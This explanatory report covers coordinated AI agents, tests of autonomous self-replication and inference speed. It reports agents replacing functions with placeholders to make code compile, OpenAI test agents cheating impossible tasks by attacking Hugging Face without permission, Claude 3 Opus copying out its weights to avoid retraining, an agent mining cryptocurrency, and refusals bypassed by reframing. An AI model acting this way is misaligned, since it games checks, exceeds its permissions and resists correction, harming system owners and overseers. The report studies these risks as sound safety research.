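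At first the agents interfered with one another's work. Two minutes into the full run, one agent used a version-control command to set aside its unfinished changes, another restored them, and a command that discards everything soon put an agent's work at risk. Sumner banned such commands and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, and the reviewers needed a new rule to stop this.

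On all six platforms, the finished code passed Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), all since fixed. The port cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program on his computer, which is independent evidence that Anthropic was shipping the new version.

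Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours in total. Sixty-four agents running nonstop for 11 days would work about 17,000 hours. If the estimate is fair, the agents saved no working hours, but they finished the port about 33 times faster because so many of them worked around the clock.

The job suited the agents unusually well. The old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and the tests could show whether it did. When the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, the workflow sorted them by file and divided them among the agents, who hardly had to communicate with one another. A team designing a new product would start with none of these advantages.

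### Agents that organised themselves

Sumner decided how his agents would divide the work. Agents have less practice at deciding this among themselves. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum to communicate in for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). According to a reader's summary, *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, agents start sub-agents easily but don't treat other agents as peers with their own goals, and highly parallel tasks are far easier for them.

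In July 2026, agents organised on a much larger scale, without permission. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were meant to be isolated. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

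In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the test was scored. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of it to the other main model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

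The agents developed a division of labour. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this one. The agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to protect shared equipment. Some persuaded agents with little of their budget left to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would inform the rest. A lone agent could not have done this, because its run would have ended with the experiment. After one agent posted a working way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds quickly dropped other projects to pursue it.

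But the agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the co-ordination helped them and how much distracted them. The agents never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for, though they probably didn't need one. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the proof for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The message board spread this mistaken belief as well as useful discoveries, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist.

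### How copies share what they learn

Agents do not change their weights while they work, so copies usually learn from one another through notes, whether they share a server or run on separate machines. Examples include the two files that guided the port of Bun and the messages in the OpenAI incident. In a smaller example, Anthropic describes having an agent test a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description to warn of the problems. Later agents that read the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

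A note is useful to every copy that reads it, but each copy has to use tokens to read it and fit it in its context. The writer must also know what to include. A skill such as judging which of two designs is likely to fail may depend on many small cues that don't fit into a list of instructions. People have the same difficulty when they write manuals.

The developer can instead change the weights. It collects records of many sessions, scores the results, and trains the model to favour the behaviour that led to good ones. Every instance started from the new weights then has the improvement without reading anything. *From Delegation to Coordination* extends this to whole teams with a method that scores complete runs by a lead agent and its sub-agents, divides the credit according to what each sub-agent's report contributed, and updates both roles. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to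 work together*, Epoch AI expects more training for teamwork as tasks get longer, since developers now often assign the agents fixed roles by hand.

People can write notes for one another, but they cannot use this second method to merge what they have learned. Each weight does the same job in every copy of a model, whereas no two brains have the same connections. Even if a surgeon could record every change that learning the violin made in one brain, another brain would have no matching connections to apply them to.

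Retraining a model is slower than leaving a note for other copies and takes far more compute, and only someone with access to the weights can do it. Mistakes are also harder to undo. An operator can read a misleading note and delete it, but retraining gives a mistaken belief to every new instance, and nobody can yet find that belief by looking through billions of weights.

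## Tests of whether agents can install copies of themselves on other machines

The agents that ported Bun and those that attacked Hugging Face all ran on machines their operators provided. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether an agent can install a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Most of the tests measure capability, so the researchers tell the agent to copy itself. A few measure propensity, which is whether the agent copies itself without being asked.

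To replicate fully, an agent must complete five stages: rent or break into a machine, move its weights there, start a replica that answers requests, keep the replica running through interruptions such as a restart, and ensure that the replica can repeat the process. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each stage would complete all five only 8% of the time. Researchers can therefore raise an agent's score considerably by completing a difficult stage for it in advance.

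### Copying with access to the target

In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents could copy themselves to a location they could already access. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, an agent built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced a separate working replica in 5 of 10 trials, and one built on Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did so in 9 of 10. Ten trials per model are too few to show that one was better than the other.

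To copy themselves, the agents explored the system to work out how they were running, made a plan and changed it when something went wrong. If another program got in the way, for example, they stopped it or restarted the machine. In one scenario the agent had to replicate when it detected that it was about to be shut down, and in another it had to make a replica that would itself replicate. As BGR points out, the agents were following orders, although these scenarios sound like attempts to survive. In a further study by the Fudan group in 2025, which Air and colleagues cite, a model with only 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time, again with direct access to the target.

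In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) covered more of the process but tested each part separately, with 86 tasks for obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, replicating onto new hardware and staying there for long periods. They concluded that the five models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

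That score is less impressive than it looks, because it is a pass@10 score, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model needs only about a 7% chance per attempt to reach 50%. Ten attempts may be realistic for renting a server, where a failure does little harm, but they are less realistic for stealing weights, because a failed attempt could alert the people guarding them.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later ran the benchmark on seven leading models for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The models did well at obtaining compute, for instance by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They struggled to replicate onto that compute and to keep their access to it. Air and colleagues report that the success rate in the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. UK AISI cautions that a model that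 passed every component might still be unable to carry out the whole sequence.

Despite this trend, two leading developers gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a model's release.

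### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, combined the stages in a single test. They placed an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. They prompted the agent to break into the second machine, find login details there and use them to install the model and its harness. Nobody helped the agent after that. A run counted as a success if the new replica answered a request.

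The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues included the commercial models to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
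| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The three Claude models came out over nine months, from May 2025 to February 2026. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered this rate of improvement the truly new part of the work. The samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. With 36 counted runs, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is roughly 65% to 90%, and the interval for Claude Opus 4 ends below 20%.

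The improvement came from installing the replica rather than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights in only 8 and got a working replica in 2. Claude Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started the inference software in 26, but got a working replica in only 6. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the weights in 35 of 36 runs and got a working replica in 29. Installing a large model is ordinary engineering work, which developers are training agents to do for legitimate reasons. It would be hard to make agents good at setting up servers for customers without also making them better at installing replicas of themselves.

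The Qwen models failed earlier. Qwen3.5-122B gained control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse. It then had to start a sub-agent with a fresh context to do the installation, but it did so in only 15 runs. According to Air and colleagues, later failures usually happened because the sub-agent's context filled up or the transfer took too long. A better harness might prevent both problems, and they had not tuned theirs for the task.

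### Refusals

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of capability, but it makes the models look more willing than they were. With refusals included, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of its runs instead of 33%, and Qwen3.5-122B in 7% instead of 19%.

Refusals are not a dependable barrier, however. Qwen3.5-122B refused none of 114 runs against a second target, but refused 327 of 421 against a third. Air and colleagues could sometimes get around refusals by describing the job as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train the model until it stops refusing. The provider of a commercial model can at least watch for such requests and cut off the customer.

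Refusals matter more when copies have to make further copies, because each new copy reads the instructions and may refuse to follow them. A single refusal ends the chain unless an earlier copy tries again.

### A chain across four countries

To test whether replicas could also copy themselves, Air and colleagues rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, installed its own weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the replica. That replica did the same in Finland, and the next one did so in India. Each target machine had a different weakness, which the prompt did not describe. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last replica was still working.

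This is self-replication in the strict sense, but one successful chain does not show how often a chain would succeed. If Qwen3.6-27B had a 33% chance at every hop, as it did against the first target, it would complete three hops in a row about 4% of the time.

Air and colleagues also measured later hops separately with Qwen3.5-122B, saving each successful replica and starting many new runs from it. Without refusals, 19% of runs succeeded at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about one chain in a thousand that completes all three hops. The decline does not show that copies get worse, because the targets differed and a replica may have a less convenient installation to work from.

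The researchers had also given each machine the location of the next one. Outside the test, an agent would have to search for its targets, and most computers on the internet lack chips that could run these models. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines that are also vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. Their test also did not cover whether an agent could stay on a machine after its owner starts to look for intruders.

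### Soft targets and conspicuous traffic

Air and colleagues deliberately made the targets easy to attack. Each had a single weakness that was simple to exploit and lacked the defences a company would normally have, such as software that detects intruders. They also stored the login details for the whole machine where the agent could reach them through the web application, which real applications rarely do. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, who told the Guardian that such test environments were like "soft jelly".

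This objection is sound for the break-in, since the success rates are almost no evidence of how often these models could enter a well-defended network. They still provide a good deal of evidence about installation, which the older models failed at even with full control of the target. Two months after Palisade published its results, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company with real defences. But those agents ran on OpenAI's own models, whose weights are not public. No test has yet combined a break-in that difficult with an agent copying its own weights.

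O'Reilly also argued that copying so much data would attract attention. A replica of Qwen3.5-122B requires a transfer of about 119 GB, which would cause an obvious spike in traffic on a network that normally carries web pages and email. Air and colleagues agree that such transfers and unusual use of the chips can be detected in principle. However, the machines that can run a large model are often in data centres where people routinely move models. In some runs, the agents chose to download the weights from Hugging Face's public site instead, which looks much like normal work.

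Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compare with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. Agents would probably be detected sooner, because most intruders, unlike them, try to stay quiet and don't need to run a large model on their victim's chips. Network traffic gives defenders a good way to catch replicas where somebody is watching, but a replica on a neglected server might still go unnoticed.

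### A worm that runs its model on captured machines

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Older worms such as WannaCry used weaknesses their creators had chosen in advance, so owners could stop them by fixing those weaknesses. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of Toronto, built a prototype worm that uses an open-weight language model to devise a separate attack for each machine it encounters. They released it on a test network of Linux computers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices.

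The prototype runs the model on captured machines with suitable chips and uses others to extend its reach. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes it as self-sustaining because its victims supply the computing power for the next attack. This design weakens the objection that few machines can run a capable model, because the worm could still pass through those that can't.

Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the network was isolated and that the group withheld some operational details to prevent misuse. People designed the worm to spread, so, like Palisade's work, it is evidence of capability, not propensity.

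### Household devices

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, asked whether an agent could spread without powerful chips. It published its findings in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026. Cheap internet-connected devices are numerous and often insecure but have little memory. The team tested the stages of self-replication in separate experiments, with different models and equipment.

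One experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, could set up an inference server on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types of machine, including Apple computers, a gaming PC and Google's specialised AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. When the model passed notes from one generation to the next, its set-up success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, Centrum.cz reports.

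In another experiment, the team used real household devices. They bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them and ran Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across all of them. No single box had enough memory for the model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, about 26 times slower than the pace that Epoch AI equates with human thought. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that at such speeds Gemma 4 would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new host, and Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. Conventional malware can start working within seconds on a machine it was written for.

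Only in the third experiment did an agent spread from device to device. The eight devices were simulated Android devices, each with an entry point that required no login. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. It was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one it reached. No other open-weight model the team tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they did not use this option effectively.

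Tom's Hardware objects that GLM-5.2 was not replicating itself, and the same is true of the Claude and GPT models in Palisade's test. The distinction matters because Llama 3.1 8B could not have continued the process alone, so switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread. Qwen3.6-27B's replicas in the four-country chain did not depend on a single server in this way. The GLM-5.2 experiment still shows that an agent can repeatedly enter a machine, install software and move on to another, which is what a person directing an attack from a rented server would want.

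Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the team's results are an upper bound because the team removed the break-in. This simplification is partly realistic, since some unbranded boxes leave the factory with the same entry point open. Centrum.cz reports that criminals already route internet traffic through millions of such boxes without the owners' knowledge. The owners might not notice a language model either, although anyone monitoring the network would see its slow, constant communication between boxes.

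The main difficulty is that models small enough to fit on the devices can't do the whole job. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models below 30 billion parameters managed the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. Saxton met a similar problem when he put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his lights. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read, but when he asked for a garage light that was not on its list of devices, it tried to switch one on. He used only six prompts, so this is only an illustration.

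Anthropic projects that models of about 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. The projection extrapolates from a general index of AI ability, and better models would not make a TV box any faster. Saxton quotes Anthropic as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* also reports Anthropic's caution that it has not shown an autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

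### Whether agents copy themselves without being told to

Zhang and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Air and colleagues cite, ran the most direct study of agents' propensity to copy themselves. They put 21 models in charge of services on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. Some copying was legitimate, since an agent could start more replicas when demand rose, much as an operator would. The researchers counted copying as excessive when an agent created more replicas than the task required, and measured how often this happened and how large the excess was. Under operational pressure, more than half of the models showed a marked tendency to over-copy.

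This definition has the advantage of not penalizing an agent merely for being able to replicate. But an agent might start too many replicas because it misjudged the load, as a human engineer might. The replicas also stayed on machines that the agent had permission to use. The result is a good reason to limit how many instances an agent can start, but it is much weaker evidence that agents would try to escape.

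In other tests, models have tried to copy themselves off the developer's machines, usually after researchers gave them a reason. In one 2024 study, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Air and colleagues reported a control rate of 0.5%. In another study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when they learned that a new model would replace them. These tests show that the behaviour can occur without a direct order, but not how often the same circumstances would arise in ordinary use or whether the attempt would get past real security.

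Air and colleagues report that the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025, even as capability rose. They suggest that this could change as developers train agents for longer tasks, because an agent that stays running and controls more resources is more likely to finish its job. But an agent could also learn to finish long jobs while respecting its limits, particularly if training penalises it for exceeding them.

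More recent evidence concerns the first stage of replication, in which an agent takes computing resources or access that nobody gave it. Live Science describes a December 2025 study by researchers linked to Alibaba in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also entered machines without permission. In both cases the agents acted for purposes other than copying themselves, so an agent with no tendency to replicate might still install a replica if extra copies helped with its task.

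## How far an unauthorised population of agents could grow

If an agent copied itself without permission, the damage would depend largely on whether the copies multiplied faster than people could find and remove them. Nobody has reported such a population in the wild, so estimates of how large one could grow rely on laboratory measurements, the history of older malware and arithmetic.

### Growth and removal

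A simple model needs four quantities:

- N is the number of working replicas.
- b is the number of new replicas each one makes per day while targets are plentiful.
- r is the fraction of replicas that defenders remove per day.
- K is the number of machines the replicas could use.

The population then changes each day by about:

bN(1 − N/K) − rN

The term in brackets is the share of usable machines that are still free. Almost all are free at first, so the population grows if b is larger than r. Growth slows as fewer machines remain free, and the population levels off at K(1 − r/b). If b is twice r, for example, the replicas end up on half the usable machines. If the replicas rent machines instead of breaking into them, K is the population's daily income divided by the daily rent of one machine.

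Copying and removal rates are easier to compare as doubling and halving times. A small population doubles every 0.69/b days if no agents are removed, and halves every 0.69/r days if no new copies are made.

The model assumes that replicas can return to a machine after someone has cleaned it. If owners also fix the weakness that let the replicas in, K shrinks and the population may die out. However, owners often can't fix weaknesses in household devices. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one.

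### Palisade's 13,000 replicas in 12 hours

Palisade built a public simulator from the replication times and success rates in its tests. In one scenario, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas within 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. That is one doubling about every 53 minutes.

A short calculation gives the same result. Suppose each replica repeatedly tries to copy itself, each attempt takes 45 minutes, and 81% of attempts succeed, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. The population then grows by 81% every 45 minutes. After 12 hours, or 16 rounds, it is about 13,000 times its original size (1.81^16).

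Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulated agents never run out of targets. Every target is as weak as those in the tests and has suitable chips, and the agents know where to find it. If the simulation ran for another 12 hours, there would be about 169 million replicas. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B, the model that Opus installed, on two H100 chips, so the replicas would need about 340 million H100s. That is roughly 300 times Epoch AI's late-2025 estimate of OpenAI's entire stock.

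The simulation also assumes that the replicas are as capable as Opus. In the real tests, the replicas were copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which replicated itself in only 19% of the runs in which it did not refuse. If every agent succeeded at that rate, the population would be about 16 after 16 rounds.

If replicas doubled every 53 minutes, people could not remove them fast enough to slow their growth much, because companies typically take days to notice an intruder. The number of suitable machines would limit their growth instead, and Palisade did not measure that number.

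### Slow growth on household devices

Household devices are plentiful, but a model running on them would take much longer to make each copy. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect a doubling time of days. According to The Herald, they call this estimate rough because it rests on one type of device and one past botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly unbranded Android TV boxes.

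A population that began on one device and doubled every three days would pass two million after 21 doublings, or 63 days. Anthropic estimates that Gemma 4, running on TV boxes, could set up inference on a new host in about three days at best. But Gemma 4 needed 15 boxes to run at all. If it had to work out the set-up of each box separately, a group of 15 would need at least 44 days to produce another group. To double in three days, it would have to save what it learned on the first box as an ordinary script and reuse it on the rest. Tom's Hardware suggests a similar hybrid, with conventional code for routine steps and a model for surprises.

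Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours per device. But the agents would work in parallel, and once there were 133,000 of them, they would do that much work every 17 days.

Whether the population became that large would depend on how quickly agents were removed. The Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that a clean-up removed 92% of Mirai, an older botnet of household devices, in 14 days. It gives this as an example of what internet providers can achieve by isolating infected networks, but does not name the study behind the figure. The rate probably applies to customers whose provider took action, and a botnet spread over many less active providers would shrink more slowly.

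If removal continued at that rate, half the replicas would disappear about every 3.8 days. The table combines this removal rate with different doubling times in a small population.

| Doubling time without removal | Effect of halving every 3.8 days |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Doubles about every 4 days |
| 3 days | Doubles about every 14 days |
| 4 days | Halves about every 97 days |

With a three-day doubling time, infecting two million devices would take more than nine months instead of 63 days, even with unlimited targets. With a finite number of targets, the population would level off at about 22% of them. With a four-day doubling time, it would shrink. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of "days" is too imprecise to distinguish these cases, so their experiments cannot show whether such a population would spread widely or disappear.

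Zhou and Freeman's forecast for the end of 2026 is about when a replicator might first work, not how many there would be. They say that if small models match GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests by then, small replicators may be possible soon after.

According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, Amodei thinks a swarm of replicators could be ready in 6 to 12 months and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The published experiments don't support any damage estimate, because they didn't measure harm or spread across real networks.

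### Two million devices, 40 chips

A population of agents running on two million devices would have less computing power than its size suggests. By Anthropic's conversion, at 15 devices per model, it could run about 133,000 instances of Gemma 4. Their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 H100 chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting 40 H100s would cost about $100 to $160 an hour.

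The instances would also be very slow. At the measured 0.39 tokens a second, one would take three days to write 100,000 tokens, the low end of what GPT-5 typically used for software work that takes a person an hour. Adding infected boxes would not make any instance faster.

The figure of 40 chips may be too high, because Anthropic's boxes shared a local network, and messages between homes would take longer. But a replicator could seek out better hardware. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in AI chips. A botnet can also do harm without much computing power, for example by flooding a website with traffic. The number of devices is therefore a better guide than processing capacity to how much a population could disrupt, though processing capacity is the better guide to how much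 thinking it could do.

### Whether agents could pay their own way

Replicas with money could buy compute instead of breaking into machines. METR set out this possibility in 2024 in its "rogue replication" threat model, which Air and colleagues summarise as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The threat model built on "autonomous replication and adaptation", which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues define in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* as acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new challenges. The argument is that an agent could earn or steal money, buy compute for more replicas, and spread them so widely that nobody could shut them all down.

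Air and colleagues put the rent for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Since cloud companies rent by the hour, a replica that earned more than its rent could pay for another almost at once. The population's total income would then limit its size. At $48 a day per replica, an income of $1 million a day could support about 21,000 replicas, if cloud companies had enough machines and agreed to rent them.

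There is much less evidence that agents can earn this money than that they can copy files. In UK AISI's tests, models were good at obtaining compute, but the tests covered separate tasks, not running a business that had to meet its expenses. The experimental agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission had found a possible source of income, but that is far from supporting itself for months. TechRadar reports Anthropic's suggestion that a worm could cover its costs by selling its services on a freelancing site. This is a hypothesis, and the TV boxes illustrate the difficulty. A group of 15 produces about 34,000 tokens a day, worth around 3 cents at an assumed price of $1 per million. The group would have to sell finished work instead of tokens, using a small, slow model.

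Agents that steal computing power don't have to earn enough to pay for it. A worm on hijacked machines pays no rent, and the machines' owners pay for the electricity, so even a tiny income is profit. Anthropic also describes agents that steal people's login details for commercial AI services and leave the victims to pay for the inference.

*Personality self-replicators* describes an even lighter kind of copy, which an agent such as OpenClaw can make by copying only the small set of text files that define it. OpenClaw runs on open-source software and calls an outside model to do its thinking. In the growth model, b and K could be much larger, since a copy takes seconds and almost any computer can run one. But the copies depend on outside services, and a model provider that recognised them could cut off many at once. A replica with its own weights spreads more slowly but is harder to stop.

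Cloud companies could also refuse to rent machines to agents. To do this reliably, they would have to identify everyone who rents a powerful server, and even then an agent might use a real person's account. Blocking payments for compute still looks easier than preventing every online fraud that could raise the money.

The most convincing part of METR's argument is that agents could evade shutdown. If defenders removed 99.9% of a population, the survivors would need only ten doublings to recover, which would take about 9 hours in Palisade's fast case and 30 days in its slow one. The Decoder reports Palisade's view that replicas in several countries would be very difficult to remove legally. However, Air and colleagues note that a rogue agent running on one of the strongest commercial models would first have to get its weights out of the company or recreate them, and might then need specialised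 hardware.

### Defenders with agents of their own

Automation can speed up removal as well as copying. Clark suggests that people may have to release defensive agents onto the internet, like white blood cells. The Decoder reports that AI could help to patch weaknesses, and that Palisade expects agents to dominate both attack and defence eventually. If defensive agents cut the halving time on household devices from 3.8 days to two, a population that would double every three days without removals would shrink.

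Replicators also face a trade-off between speed and stealth, which helps defenders. TechRadar reports Anthropic's point that a worm's network traffic is conspicuous, so spreading faster makes it easier to detect. A worm that slows down to avoid detection lowers its copying rate, b. Many homes have no network monitoring, so detecting a slow worm there depends heavily on internet providers.

Manufacturers can reduce K by selling devices without default passwords, which British law already requires, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. The article also reports that Anthropic's researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to such measures. They could plausibly do so where devices have another weakness, but even a clever agent would have few ways to break into a device that accepts no outside connections.

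Several outside experts worry more about people using AI than about agents acting on their own. The Herald reports that Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that human attackers with AI were the biggest current threat, and cautioned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work. An attacker who wants speed has little reason to send a model to every victim, because a conventional worm is already fast. Such a worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, and AI could help someone write one, according to Tom's Hardware.

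GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* includes a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. When they assumed that AI had made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These are opinions about a hypothetical capability, but they suggest that AI could make worms much more costly even if no worm carries a model.

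### Replication in developers' safety rules

Anthropic removed replication as a trigger for the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 in two steps. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. The second version, published in 2025, moved replication to a research category. Air and colleagues record this change but do not give OpenAI's reasons for it.

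The growth model suggests a reason for the change. A high score on a replication test mostly indicates a higher b, but the harm also depends on usable machines, income and removal, which a test of the AI model alone does not measure. Hacking ability may be a better trigger, because a replicator needs it to reach new machines and it is dangerous even without replication.

The argument against dropping the threshold is that a developer can test replication before a release but may not learn K and r until replicas are already spreading. Dropping the threshold also removes a commitment to act on the results, even if the company keeps running the tests, as Anthropic has with its household-device experiments.

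Neither company's framework could stop the replicas in Palisade's tests, however. They ran on open-weight Qwen models, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI controls.

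## How fast an agent works, and what makes it wait

An agent's speed on a job depends on how quickly its model produces tokens, how many tokens the job needs, and how long the agent waits for tools and people. Operators can now buy tokens at up to 14 times the standard speed. Jobs speed up by less than that, because a faster model does not shorten a software test, a colleague's review or a chemical reaction.

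### Why a model writes one token at a time

A model can read a long text in parallel because all the tokens are already there, but it has to write one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. To produce the next token, the model runs the text so far through all its layers and calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The inference software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

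For each token, the chip has to fetch the active weights, which are the ones the model uses for that token. The memory right beside a normal chip's arithmetic units is too small for a large model, so the weights have to cross from separate memory every time. This sets a floor on the time per token:

minimum time per token = bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth

In the earlier example, a 54 GB model with 27 billion parameters on an H100, each token takes at least about 16 milliseconds, which means at most 62 tokens a second. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 3 tokens a second.

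The arithmetic takes much less time. The model needs about 54 billion operations per token, and a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second finishes them in 0.14 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so faster memory would speed up a lone instance, but faster arithmetic alone would hardly help.

The minimum time per token can be much lower when a model uses only some of its weights for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters at 1 byte each, but only 50 billion are active, the chips have to read 50 GB per token instead of 1,000 GB. This advantage shrinks when a server runs many instances together, because the instances need different weights and the chips have to read more of the model.

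### Ways to produce tokens faster

The simplest way to reduce the minimum time per token is to read fewer bytes. Rounding each weight to 1 byte instead of 2 lets the model in the example write up to 124 tokens a second, with some loss of accuracy.

An operator can also split the weights over several chips, which read their parts at the same time. Eight H100s can read 54 GB in 2 milliseconds. But the chips have to combine their partial results before the model can continue, and each exchange takes time however little data it carries. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a minimum of 30 microseconds for one common type of exchange between H100s. With two exchanges in each of the model's 64 layers, the delays add up to 3.8 milliseconds per token. The eight chips generate about 170 tokens a second, less than three times as many as one chip. Adding more chips could not raise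 the speed above 260 tokens a second, because the exchange delays would remain.

Epoch AI considers this delay crucial to explaining why companies don't run models much faster. Without it, they could keep splitting a model over more chips and quadruple its speed each time they doubled the cost per token. With the delay included, Epoch estimates that quadrupling the size of a model that uses all its weights roughly halves its speed, and that doubling such a model's speed takes chips with about eight times the memory bandwidth.

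Running fewer instances on a chip at once also speeds up each one. In the earlier example, a lone instance on the H100 wrote about 1.5 times as fast as each of ten sharing it, but the chip's total output was only about a seventh as large as with ten. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about $13 with one instance and $2 with ten.

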